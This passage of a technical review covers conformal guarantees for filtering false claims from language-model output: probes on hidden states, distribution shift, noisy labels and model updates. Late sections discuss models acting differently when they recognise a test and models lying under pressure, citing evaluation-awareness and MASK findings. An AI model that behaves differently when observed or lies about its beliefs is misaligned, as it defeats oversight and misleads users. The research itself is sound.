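| 0% | 0.940 | 0.054 | 25% |
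| 5% | 0.956 | 0.012 | 54% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.001 | 68% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.001 | 77% |

The loss falls because random label errors make the filter look worse than it is. With 15% of labels flipped, about 15% of the kept claims appear false even if all of them are true. The observed loss can then fall to 4.6% only if at least 69% of calibration responses are empty. The guarantee still holds, but users lose answers because of the bad labels. Atabuzzaman and colleagues note that systematic errors could instead make the threshold too lenient, for example if the labelling model accepted the same false claims as the model under test.

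The paper lists several other limits. The score requires access to the model's probabilities, which some companies don't provide, and an extra pass through the model for every claim. Someone could design an image or prompt that pushes the model towards "Yes", which would void the guarantee. Any update to the model requires a new calibration, even if the product's name stays the same. The paper describes the 17% level as a demonstration, doesn't recommend it for real use, and advises keeping human oversight where safety is at stake.

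## Experiments with scores read from a model's hidden states

Stated confidence, agreement between samples and the yes/no probability all come from a model's output. Hidden states come earlier in the computation and might contain evidence of an error that the output doesn't show. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect this. A language model writes one word at a time and can't revise earlier words. "Pluto is the smallest" is a plausible start to a sentence, because Pluto used to be the smallest planet, but few true endings remain. GPT-4 continued with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false.

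After writing a statement, the model must still predict what comes next, and the text that follows a false statement tends to differ from the text that follows a true one. For example, a false statement might be followed by a note that it is a misconception. So a model that predicts text well should compute something about the truth of what it has just written, even if it does so too late to prevent the error.

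### Early probes and the problem of negation

Azaria and Mitchell tested this idea on 6,084 true and false statements about six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For each topic, they trained a small neural network on a model's hidden states for statements about the other five, then tested it on that topic. At the best layer, the network classified 71% of statements correctly with Meta's OPT-6.7B and 83% with Llama-2-7B. About half the statements were true, so guessing would give about 50%. The same kind of network trained on vectors from BERT, an older text encoder, reached only 54%.

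Asking OPT-6.7B directly, with a few worked examples, also gave 54%. This comparison overstates the probe's advantage over asking, because OPT-6.7B was very poor at judging these statements, while the larger models that Kadavath and colleagues tested could do much better when asked.

Burns, Ye and colleagues had proposed a probe without labels in 2022. It looks for a pattern in the hidden states that gives opposite verdicts to a statement and its negation. By Azaria and Mitchell's account, it improved on asking the model directly by about four percentage points. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, note that when probes and outputs disagreed, probes tended to be more accurate, and that some researchers concluded that models "lie". (A later section discusses whether a probe reads what a model takes to be true or only what correlates with correctness.)

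In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that both kinds of probe fail under small changes to the statements. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA-30B and tested them on negated sentences, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes classified 81–83% of scientific facts correctly but only 37–41% of the negated versions, which is worse than guessing. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts only to 53–60%. They conclude that the probes had probably learned some feature that goes along with truth in simple sentences. One such feature would be whether the words in a sentence usually belong together, as "earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't".

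A conformal filter built on such a probe keeps its guarantee if negated sentences are as common in the calibration data as in deployment, but it removes many true claims. If negated sentences appear only in deployment, the guarantee can also fail.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements at every layer. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were nearly perfect on such statements, but in layers 4 to 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0. Probes in the middle layers handled negation well. Probing too early a layer can therefore cause the failure on negation, but that doesn't explain Levinstein and Herrmann's result, since they probed layers 52 to 60 of a 60-layer model.

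*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measures how much of a probe's accuracy on new statements a classifier can match using only their wording. It re-examines probes that Marks and Tegmark published in 2023 for Llama-2. After training on comparisons of numbers, the probes classified 97% of Spanish–English translations correctly, while a classifier given only the words reached 49%. This is good evidence that the hidden states contain something about truth that carries over to other subjects. But when probes were trained on "larger than" and tested on "smaller than", they reached 55% with the 70-billion-parameter model and 7% with the 13-billion one, barely better than the wording classifier's 0%. The wording classifier presumably failed because replacing "larger" with "smaller" reverses the truth of a statement and leaves the numbers unchanged.

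### A score from every layer

Wang and colleagues use hidden states without training a probe. Their method, Layerwise CP, measures how much the question helps the model to predict an answer at each layer. Normally, only the last layer's hidden states go through the model's output step, which turns a vector into probabilities for the next word. Layerwise CP applies that step to every layer:

1. Sample a pool of responses to the question.
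2. For each response and each layer, compute the average surprise of its words, −log p, when the model has the question in its prompt. Wang and colleagues call this average an entropy.
3. Compute the same average without the question, and subtract the average from step 2. If the surprise is 5 without the question and 2 with it, the layer contributes 3.
4. Add up the differences over all layers.
5. Rescale the sums so that the lowest in the pool becomes 0 and the highest becomes about 1.
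6. Average the rescaled sums of all responses that give the same answer.
7. Average the result equally with the answer's frequency in the pool.

In symbols, for a response y with T words, a question x and layer ℓ, the layer's contribution is

I_ℓ = (1/T) Σ [log p_ℓ(word | earlier words, x) − log p_ℓ(word | earlier words)],

where the sum runs over the words of the response.

Suppose six of ten samples give answer A, with an average rescaled sum of 0.4, and three give answer B, with an average of 0.9. A scores (0.4 + 0.6)/2 = 0.50 and B scores (0.9 + 0.3)/2 = 0.60, so B ranks higher even though A is twice as frequent. An output-based score using only frequency would rank A first.

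The internal half measures how strongly an answer depends on the question, not whether the answer is true. Asking "What is the capital of Australia?" makes the wrong answer, "Sydney", much more likely, so the score helps only if the question raises the probability of the correct answer, "Canberra", by more.

The rescaling can also score a unanimous answer far below a nearly unanimous one on multiple-choice questions, where each response is a single letter and identical letters get identical sums. If all fifty samples choose C, the highest and lowest sums are equal, so the published formula gives C an internal score of 0 and a final score of 0.5. If 49 samples choose C, one chooses B, and C has the higher sum, its final score is 0.99. This can't invalidate the guarantee, but it makes scores harder to compare between questions.

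### Calibrating on one subject and testing on another

Wang and colleagues' main test uses MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions that mostly have ten options. They set the threshold on questions from one discipline and apply it to another. They compare Layerwise CP with SConU-Pro, an earlier conformal method that relies on the model's outputs, for five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The miss rate is the share of questions whose set lacks the correct answer:

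| Model | Miss rate, SConU-Pro | Miss rate, Layerwise CP | Set size, SConU-Pro | Set size, Layerwise CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 15.3% | 12.8% | 2.31 | 1.91 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 14.5% | 12.0% | 2.18 | 1.82 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13.6% | 11.0% | 2.03 | 1.68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% | 11.4% | 2.10 | 1.74 |
| Vicuna-13B | 14.8% | 12.3% | 2.24 | 1.87 |
| Average | 14.4% | 11.9% | 2.17 | 1.80 |

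A looser threshold lowers the miss rate but makes the sets larger. Layerwise CP reduced both the miss rate and the set size for every model, which suggests that it ranks answers better. The sets shrank most on difficult transfers involving mathematics, physics, chemistry and engineering.

It is less clear whether Layerwise CP stayed within its target error rate in this test, because Wang and colleagues don't state the target for these figures. Elsewhere they use targets of 10%, 20% and 30%. When calibration and test questions came from the same mixture of subjects, Layerwise CP had a miss rate of 8.7% at the 10% target and 16.9% at the 20% target. A change of subject would normally raise the miss rate, so its 11.9% here best fits a 10% target. If the target was 10%, both methods exceeded it, Layerwise CP by less. Wang and colleagues say that their score ranks answers better when subjects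 differ, but that it doesn't restore the guarantee.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the hidden states. Half of the score is answer frequency, and the last layer's contribution comes from the model's ordinary output probabilities. Wang and colleagues weighted the two halves equally, following earlier work, which avoids tuning the weights on the test data. But they don't report results for either half alone, so their experiment supports the combined score without showing how much the earlier layers contribute.

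The advantage was smaller when the subject did not change. On MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions, with a 30% target, the miss rate for Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 23.2% to 22.6% and the average set shrank from 1.70 answers to 1.63. On TriviaQA, the same model's miss rate fell from 21.5% to 19.2% and its average set shrank from 2.30 to 1.98. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, the average set shrank from 2.42 to 2.09, but the miss rate rose from 22.3% to 22.6%.

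### One probe for several tasks

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether a probe trained on one task works on others. They used seven datasets: three of general knowledge (TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA), one of reading comprehension, one of biology and two of mathematics. Qwen-2.5-7B, Phi-4-Mini and Llama-3.1-8B answered the questions, and a language model judged their answers against the references. For each dataset, Azizian and colleagues trained a linear probe on the hidden state at the end of the answer. The probe's score is θ · h + b, where h is the hidden state, θ is a learned direction and b is a constant.

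The probes worked on their own tasks but mostly did much worse on others. Those trained on general-knowledge questions worked on one another's tasks, but those trained on biology or mathematics did not transfer well. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine below 0.5 (1 means the same direction and 0 means at right angles), although the cosine for TriviaQA and Natural Questions was above 0.7.

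Calling these directions "orthogonal" is an overstatement, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and two random directions in 3,584 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Angles are also only an indirect measure of how differently two probes rank answers. Probes that point in different directions can still rank answers alike if they differ only along dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. In the experiment, similarity between directions accounted for about a third of the variation in how well probes transferred (R² = 0.35). The drop in AUROC on new tasks is therefore stronger evidence than the angles.

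Azizian and colleagues tried several remedies. They trained a probe on six tasks and tested it on the seventh, looked for the best weighted sum of the six separate probes, and replaced the linear probe with a mixture of sixteen small networks. All of these did worse on the seventh task than a linear probe trained on it. But when they trained one linear probe on all seven tasks together, it did only slightly worse than the specialised probes. So a single direction can work reasonably well for many tasks if it is chosen using labelled examples from each of them.

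*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on three other datasets, where their average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66 depending on the model. Probes trained on each dataset separately did much better, so the hidden states did contain the information that the TruthfulQA probes missed. On HaluEval, a collection of hallucinated answers, the TruthfulQA probes did worse than chance, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, while a probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. Training on several datasets together improved transfer in all five instruction-tuned models tested.

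*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports better transfer. With Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than Azizian and colleagues used, probes transferred well among five types of truth but failed to detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Again, a probe trained on all the domains together worked across all of them.

### Conformal thresholds on an unfamiliar task

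Azizian and colleagues also tested whether a conformal threshold could make a probe safe to use on a new task. They trained the probe on six tasks and required that it accept at most 30% of the wrong answers on the seventh. Unlike the guarantees discussed so far, this one limits the chance that the probe accepts a wrong answer, whatever share of the answers is wrong.

They compared the probe's default threshold, ordinary split conformal prediction, and a stricter conformal method designed for new tasks. The figures cover all seven choices of test task, with five repetitions:

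| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Correct answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Split conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Multi-task conformal | 9% | 23% | 24% |

Split conformal prediction met the target on average, but the 80th percentile was well above it. A user with one new task could easily have ended up with a filter that accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. The multi-task method kept the 80th percentile below 30%, but it rejected about three-quarters of the correct answers.

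The share of accepted answers that are wrong depends on the accuracy of the original answers. If half of the original answers are wrong, these averages imply that 31% of the answers accepted under split conformal prediction are wrong (25 out of every 81), compared with 27% under the multi-task method (9 out of 33). The multi-task method's stricter threshold rejects more than half of the correct answers that split conformal prediction accepted, while making the accepted answers only slightly more reliable. Azizian and colleagues attribute the loss of correct answers to the probe, whose direction does not match the new task.

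### Why the two results are compatible

Layerwise CP transferred fairly well between subjects, whereas the linear probes failed to transfer between tasks. One reason is that Layerwise CP mainly compares candidate answers to the same question. If physics questions doubled the internal sum of every response, or added 10 to it, the rescaling would remove the change. Layerwise CP also applies the model's own output step to every layer, so it has no learned direction that could fit one subject and not another.

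A linear probe, by contrast, scores every answer on one scale for all questions. Azizian and colleagues found that hidden states cluster by task, and that they differ more between tasks than between right and wrong answers. Moving from one cluster to another can raise or lower every score on a task, so a threshold set on another task accepts too many or too few answers. The AUROC also fell, which a uniform shift can't explain because it keeps the answers within a task in the same order, so the probe's direction was also wrong.

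The tests also differed in difficulty. MMLU-Pro has the same multiple-choice format in every subject, whereas Azizian and colleagues moved between trivia, biology and arithmetic. Half of the Layerwise score is answer frequency, which needs no probe. Neither paper ran both kinds of score on the same data, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

On multiple-choice questions, identical answers have identical sums. Because answers are compared only within a question, the candidate with the highest sum gets an internal score of about 1 whenever the sums differ, even if the model's answers are no better than guesses. Only the frequency half of that candidate's score can show how reliable the model is on that question. This is less of a problem for building sets of candidates than for deciding whether to answer at all, because that decision requires comparing one question with another.

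### Deciding whether to answer

In *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a score for deciding whether a model should answer or abstain. Each layer of a language model contains an attention block, which moves information between words, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which Xu and colleagues treat as the main store of facts. For every generated word, they measure how much the MLPs contribute to the hidden state, how far the hidden state rotates from step to step, and how close it is to the average directions for correct and for incorrect answers. They track rotation because rotating a final hidden state can change which next word ranks highest, while lengthening it can't.

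They reduce these measurements to two distances, one from the typical pattern for correct answers and one from that for incorrect answers. A trained classifier combines the distances with the probability the model gave to the word, and the response's score is an average over its words. The score is therefore only partly internal, like Layerwise CP's.

The threshold fixes how often the system answers. With n calibration questions and no ties, it answers a new question with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). A random score would meet this guarantee too. Xu and colleagues then use Bayes' rule to bound the probability that a given answer is correct:

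P(correct | answered) ≥ (1 − β) / (1 − α + 1/(n + 1)) · c/n.

Here c is the number of correct calibration answers, and 1 − β is a lower bound on the probability that a correct answer passes the threshold.

This would be a guarantee about the answers that users read, which claim filtering doesn't normally provide. But the proof treats the observed accuracy c/n as the true probability of a correct answer. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the score is random, so 60% of the answers the system gives are correct. If 68 of 100 calibration answers are correct and the system answers half of all questions, the formula typically yields a lower bound of about 67%, which is above the true 60%. A calibration set of this size has 68 or more correct answers about 6% of the time. Xu and colleagues also compute β from the calibration data, which makes the problem worse. The errors shrink as the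 calibration set grows, and the hypothesis tests from *Learn then Test* could give a valid bound.

As a ranking, the score did well. Xu and colleagues tested it on six datasets with three models. These are the average AUROCs over the datasets:

| Score | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry-based | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| SAR (word probabilities weighted by relevance) | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
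| Semantic entropy (agreement between samples) | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Yes/no probability | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

With Gemma, the advantage over the best alternative ranged from 0.01 on CommonsenseQA to 0.16 on TruthfulQA. Under conformal abstention, 75% of the answers given were correct on average.

Using hidden states did not guarantee a good score. ATRMD, another score based on distances between internal vectors, averaged only 0.52 with Gemma, and the untrained hidden-state score that Atabuzzaman and colleagues tried on image descriptions was similarly weak. Unlike the alternatives in the table, Xu and colleagues' score is trained on labelled answers. To check whether this training explained the gain, they trained the same kind of classifier on each alternative and found little or no improvement. But a classifier that receives a single number can do little except rescale it. They did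 not include the fairer comparison, an ordinary probe trained on the same labels and hidden states.

They also split each dataset, using half as reference examples, 30% to train the classifier, and 10% each for calibration and testing. The typical patterns for correct and incorrect answers therefore came from the same task as the test questions, so the results don't show whether this score would avoid the failures that Azizian and colleagues found on new tasks.

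## Tests in which calibration and use differ

A probe that fails on a new task is one case of a wider problem. Exchangeability can fail after calibration if users ask different questions, if the labels don't match the truth, or if the model changes. Mohri and Hashimoto warn that their guarantee may not hold if the inputs change drastically. A simple inequality limits how much a change can weaken the guarantee.

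### How far the success rate can fall

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. It runs from 0, when they are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. Once calibration has fixed the threshold, moving to a distribution at distance d can add at most d to the probability that the filtered response contains a false claim. Averaged over calibration sets, the failure rate is therefore at most α + d. With α = 10% and a distance of 0.2, failures could reach 30%.

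The failure rate rises by the full distance only in the worst case. Suppose a fifth of new questions concern a subject that never came up in calibration, and the filter fails on all of them. The distance is 0.2, but the failure rate rises from 10% to 0.8 × 10% + 20% = 28%, because the filter would have failed on some of the questions they replaced. It reaches 30% only if the filter would have succeeded on every replaced question. A shift can also make questions easier and lower the failure rate.

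A team that knew the distance was at most 0.05 could calibrate at α = 5% and still guarantee 90%. At a distance of 0.1 or more, this correction allows no errors, so the filter would have to return nothing.

Usually nobody knows the distance, but it only has to be small for the number that calibration uses, such as the score of the highest-scoring false claim in each response. Questions can change in many ways without affecting that number. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) stresses this point because the distance between whole examples can be far larger.

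Their general bound also covers calibration data with no single source, such as questions that drift from month to month. Each calibration example i gets a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ wᵢdᵢ / (1 + Σ wᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of examples and the same sequence with example i and the new example swapped. For exchangeable data, every dᵢ is zero, so the weights don't reduce coverage. For drifting data, Barber and colleagues suggest weights that shrink by a constant factor with age. This makes the effective sample smaller. With a factor of 0.99, the weights never add up to more than 99, however many old examples the team keeps. On Australian electricity data, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below 90% over a long stretch, while that of the weighted intervals stayed close to 90%.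 *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) builds on the same bound.

For independent examples, Barber and colleagues show that dᵢ is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the two examples' distributions. With d = 0.2, equal weights and a large calibration set, the guaranteed coverage is only 54%. The simple argument guarantees 70%, so it is better when all the calibration examples come from one source.

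### Calibrating on another model's claims

Chen and colleagues tested what happens when calibration and test claims come from different models. Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M each wrote responses and rated their own claims, with a reference text in the prompt. For each model, Chen and colleagues compared two calibration sets of 50 examples, one from the GPT-4 output that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled by hand and the other from the model itself.

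When the threshold was set on the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, especially at high targets. The drop was marked for Qwen3-4B on MATH, probably because GPT-4 made few errors there, so a threshold set on its solutions is lenient for a model that makes more mistakes. Some of the entailment models met the target with Qwen3-4B, but they kept far fewer true claims, and they also missed it with Llama-3.2-3B.

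This test changed both the model that wrote the responses and the way they were labelled, so it can't separate the two effects. GPT-4 had worked without a reference text, and human labellers had counted subjective claims in its responses as true, whereas gpt-5-nano, which labelled the test responses, counted ambiguous claims as false. With only fifty examples and a 90% target, chance variation in the calibration sample alone also moves the success rate by about 4 points.

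### Planting plausible errors

In another test, Chen and colleagues left the calibration data unchanged but replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the test responses with false ones. They had gpt-5-nano rewrite each claim as a false one that a model might plausibly produce, then judge whether the result could have been its own. If the answer was no, they tried again.

On biographies, the share of error-free responses fell sharply as the proportion of planted claims rose, for all three scoring models tested. On MATH, it fell quickly even when only 10% of claims were planted, perhaps because changing a single number is enough to make a step false. A stricter target recovered some of the loss but removed many more true claims.

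Planted claims do damage in two ways: they add to the number of false claims, and they may score higher than the model's usual errors. The invented example of five claims per response, with a score of AUROC 0.82 and a threshold that gives 90% on clean data, can separate the two effects. These are the shares of responses that end up free of error:

| True claims replaced | Planted claims score like ordinary errors | Planted claims score like true claims |
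|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 86% | 73% |
| 25% | 81% | 52% |
| 50% | 72% | 28% |

Most of the damage comes from errors that the score can't recognise. A higher error rate alone does much less.

Chen and colleagues then planted errors in the calibration set too, at rates of 10%, 25% and 50%, while keeping the rate in the test set at 25%. The filter still missed its target at 10% but met it at 25%, as the proof predicts, because the two sets were exchangeable again. But many more responses came back empty, most of all on MATH. In the invented example, suppose planted errors that score like true claims replace a quarter of the true claims, both in calibration and in use. To get back to 90%, the filter can keep only 10% of the remaining true claims instead of 51%, and it leaves 66% of responses empty instead of 6%.

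These tests are deliberately adversarial. A quarter of a model's true claims wouldn't normally become false at once, although a search tool that returned outdated or doctored text might have a similar effect. Preparing for such errors also requires a good guess at how common they will be and what they will look like.

### Reweighting the calibration set

Less adversarial shifts are easier to correct. *CoFact* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) considers a stream of prompts whose mix of topics changes over time. Suppose half the calibration questions are medical and half are general, and the threshold fails on 15% of the medical ones and 5% of the general ones, which is 10% overall. If medical questions grow to 80% of use, the failure rate rises to 13%. Giving each medical calibration question a weight of 1.6 (0.8/0.5) and each general one a weight of 0.4 (0.2/0.5) makes the calibration set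 match the new mix. The threshold is then raised until the weighted failure rate is back at 10%.

Each weight is a density ratio, which is how common an example is now divided by how common it was in calibration. With the true ratios, the failure rate is at most α for each new response. This relies on two assumptions beyond those of ordinary calibration:

- For a given prompt, response and set of claims, the probability that each claim is true must stay the same. An election can break this for questions about who holds an office, and so can a change in how the team labels claims.
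- No kind of example may become more common by more than a fixed factor, which rules out kinds that never occurred in calibration.

Even a finite ratio can be too large to be useful. With 1,000 calibration examples of average weight 1, a new question with a ratio of 120 carries 120/1,120, or 10.7%, of the total weight. Its calibration number is unknown, so the method has to treat it as infinitely high. Because 10.7% exceeds α = 10%, the threshold is also infinite and the filter returns nothing.

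CoFact has to estimate the ratios. Some earlier methods for changing data adjust the threshold after learning whether each answer was right, but users of a language model rarely supply that information. CoFact instead uses unlabelled text, comparing recent responses with the calibration set through a pool of simple models that cover different stretches of time. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates its ratios from embeddings of the prompts and warns that they can become highly unbalanced when the shift is large. Barber and colleagues point out that even if the data are exchangeable, weights computed from the data might lose the guarantee, while weights fixed in advance would keep it.

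Hu and colleagues prove that the gap between α and the average failure rate over time shrinks towards zero as the calibration set and the number of rounds grow. The guarantee applies only to that average, so a failure rate of 2% in the first half of the year and 18% in the second would satisfy it. Hu and colleagues report that CoFact outperformed methods that assume exchangeability on MedLFQA, WikiData and WildChat+, a new collection based on prompts from real users.

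CoFact would probably not have caught the errors that Chen and colleagues planted. Changing a date in a sentence barely alters its embedding, so the weights would be nearly the same for the false version and the true one.

### Declining unfamiliar questions

A system can also refuse questions that look unlike the calibration set. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, do this with a significance test on the model's uncertainty u, which they measure by predictive entropy (roughly, how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers). For N calibration questions, the p-value of a new question is

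p = (1 + number of calibration questions with uncertainty at least u) / (N + 1).

If only 4 of 99 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, p is 0.05. The system declines to answer when p is at or below a chosen level. If that level is 5% and the data are exchangeable, the system declines at most 5% of questions.

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B on the subjects of MMLU-Pro. The threshold was set on psychology questions with an allowed error rate of 28%, then applied to 13 other subjects. Error rates typically exceeded 28%, and in mathematics the prediction sets missed the correct answer 83% of the time. The rise from 28% to 83% implies that the distributions of psychology and mathematics questions were at least 0.55 apart in total variation distance. After the test removed the unfamiliar questions, the error rate in mathematics was 15%.

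That fall implies that the system declined many questions. Before the test, the sets contained the correct answer for 17 of every 100 mathematics questions. If the sets did not change, at most those 17 can be successes afterwards. Successes make up 85% of the questions answered, so the system answered at most 20 questions in 100 and declined at least 80.

A stricter version, SConU-Pro (the method that Layerwise CP was compared with), counts a calibration question only if its own prediction set, calibrated on the remaining questions, contained the correct answer. Suppose ten of 99 calibration questions are at least as uncertain as the new one, but the sets contained the correct answer for only three of them. The p-value then falls from 0.11 to 0.04. The stricter p-value is never larger than the original and is often smaller, so at the 5% level it can reject more than 5% of ordinary questions,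 although Wang and colleagues present both as valid p-values. With SConU-Pro, error rates stayed within the limit across subjects, but most were zero, which suggests that it accepted mainly easy questions.

Wang and colleagues also saw error rates slightly above target within a single subject, which they attribute to outliers. For Qwen-2-7B on health questions, the error rate averaged 10.2% over 100 random splits, against a limit of 10%. Each split divided one pool of questions at random, so the two halves were exchangeable. The standard deviation between splits was nearly 3 points, so an average excess of 0.2 points is well within what chance would produce.

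SConU's main weakness when used with a self-assessment score is that its warning signal is also a self-assessment. The test flags questions that leave the model unusually uncertain. Self-consistent errors have low entropy, so those questions get high p-values and pass. Passing shows only that a question's uncertainty isn't unusually high, not that the question is exchangeable with the calibration set. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that SConU excludes deviating questions and leaves answering them to later work.

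### Labels that are wrong in the same direction

Calibration labels can be wrong even when the calibration questions match those seen in use. When a language model grades the calibration set, the guarantee covers only errors as judged by that model, so the true error rate depends on the model's grading mistakes.

Random errors in the calibration labels usually make the result too cautious, as happened when Atabuzzaman and colleagues flipped labels at random. Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, calibrated an image classifier on labels from single annotators, who disagreed with the majority of about 50 annotators on roughly 5% of images. At a 90% target, the prediction sets contained the majority's label about 93% of the time. Coverage rises because a wrong label usually gets a very low score. As a rough calculation, suppose 5 of every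 100 calibration labels are wrong and all 5 are among the 10 lowest scores. The threshold then excludes only 5 of the 95 correct labels, so coverage is about 95%.

Label errors can also lower coverage when they follow a pattern. In simulations with ten classes and 5% of labels wrong, Einbinder and colleagues found coverage of around 94% when the errors were spread evenly. Coverage fell below 90% when the errors turned the rarest class into the most common one, as might happen if doctors tended to record rare abnormal scans as normal. They also prove that, for any label noise, some score gives lower coverage than it would with clean labels. They call such cases pathological and consider a correction unnecessary for most users. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) points out that their results cover only certain forms of random error.

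In claim filtering, the main concern is a grader that has learned the same falsehoods as the model it grades. Rejecting a true claim can only make the threshold stricter, but accepting a false one can make it looser, especially when the model is confident of the claim. Suppose 5% of all claims in the five-claim example are falsehoods that both models rate as true, and the filter always keeps them. By the grader's verdicts, 90% of responses are free of error, but only 69% actually are.

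The available corrections require information that few teams have. Einbinder and colleagues adjust α by roughly the total variation distance between true and noisy labels. Their formula adds this distance to α, apparently by misprint, since their argument requires subtracting it. They concede that the distance is hard to estimate. It would also often be too large for this correction to be useful, since gpt-5-nano disagreed with human labellers on about 23% of claims. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) presents a method that removes the coverage gap, but only when errors are spread uniformly and their rate is known.

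A more practical check is to have people audit a sample of filtered responses. The true failure rate is at most α plus the share of filtered responses that contain a false claim the grader accepted. If α is 10% and auditors find such a claim in 5% of the sampled responses, the failure rate by the auditors' standards is at most about 15%, subject to sampling error.

### Updates to the model

Chen and colleagues conclude from their tests that calibration data must come from the same generator and scorer that the team will deploy. When a model scores its own claims, an update changes both the generator and the scorer, and it can break the guarantee even if the new model ranks claims as well as the old one. Suppose an update raises every score in the five-claim example by half a standard deviation. The AUROC stays at 0.82, but more false claims pass the old threshold, so the share of error-free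 responses drops from 90% to 80% until the team recalibrates.

Recalibration takes little work for short factual questions, because the team can run the new model on the same questions and reuse the correct answers. Claim filtering needs new labels, since the updated model will make different claims. Before those labels are ready, the team can compare the scores of old and new responses. If the distributions differ, the old threshold may be wrong. It could still be wrong if they match, because the new model might give the same scores to less accurate claims.

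A model could also behave differently in calibration and in use without being updated. Calibration questions often come from public benchmarks and look like test questions. A model that recognises them might answer more carefully, or state its confidence more cautiously, than it does with users. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the rate of this recognition, called evaluation awareness, rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Their work concerned covert misbehaviour, not factual questions, and a model that recognises a test may not behave differently in it.

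If a model recognises 20.6% of calibration questions as tests and behaves differently only on those, the total variation distance between calibration and use is at most 0.206. In the worst case, a 90% guarantee would then fall to 69.4%. At a recognition rate of 2%, it would fall to 88%.

No conformal study appears to have tested this. Chen and colleagues varied the source of the claims and planted errors, and Wang and colleagues varied the subject, but neither group varied whether the model could detect that it was being tested. A direct experiment could give a model the same questions in benchmark format and in ordinary user conversations, then compare the scores and error rates. A team can avoid most of the problem by calibrating on a random sample of real user questions and labelling the responses afterwards. If the prompts that elicit the scores are also the same, nothing in the model's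 input distinguishes calibration from use.

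## Factual accuracy and honesty: what the guarantee covers

Even when calibration matches use exactly, the labels record only whether each claim is true. They don't record whether the model took it to be true, so factual accuracy and honesty can come apart. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia:

| Answer | The model believes its answer | The model believes the other city is the capital |
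|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" (true) | Accurate and honest | Accurate but dishonest |
| "Sydney" (false) | Inaccurate but honest | Inaccurate and dishonest |

A misinformed model could give an accurate but dishonest answer if someone told it to answer incorrectly. When a model guesses, such as by inventing a birth date for an obscure person, it may have no settled belief about the answer. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and is made with the intent that someone accept it as true.

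A conformal guarantee with truth labels limits the total for the bottom row of the table. This gives some protection against lies. If at most 10% of filtered responses contain a false claim, at most 10% contain a false claim that the model disbelieved. But the guarantee doesn't show how the errors divide between mistakes and lies.

### Two models with the same guarantee

Suppose two models each write 200 responses of five claims, and each model makes 900 true claims and 100 false ones. One model learned 100 falsehoods as fact and repeats them, while the other has the right information on all 100 points but states the opposite. Suppose also that each claim in one set has the same score and label as the corresponding claim in the other.

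Each response contributes the score of its highest-scoring false claim to the calibration. These scores are the same for both models, so both get the same threshold and keep the same claims. With α = 10% and no ties among the false claims, 19 of each model's 200 calibration responses still contain false claims after filtering, which are all mistakes for one model and all lies for the other.

This calculation does not involve belief. Atabuzzaman and colleagues, for instance, call their scores "introspective", but they label each claim only by whether the image supports it.

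The two models could have identical scores only if the second also misreported its confidence. If it sincerely answered a yes/no question about each claim, it would rate every lie low and every true claim high. The AUROC would then be 1, and the filter could remove all the lies and keep all the true claims. So a model that lies in its answers can still supply an excellent conformity score, and a high AUROC is no evidence that the unfiltered answers were honest. The first model is sincere throughout, but its score may be poor because it can't flag errors it doesn't recognise.

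The difference between the models also matters when conditions change, because lies may depend on the incentives in the prompt, while mistakes made in ignorance depend mostly on the subject. Ren and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-4o lied in response to 44.5% of prompts designed to pressure it. Suppose a team calibrates on neutral questions, but a tenth of the prompts in use apply this kind of pressure. If the filter catches none of the resulting lies and all other answers fail at the usual 10% rate, the overall failure rate rises to about 14%.

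### Insincere scores can still be valid

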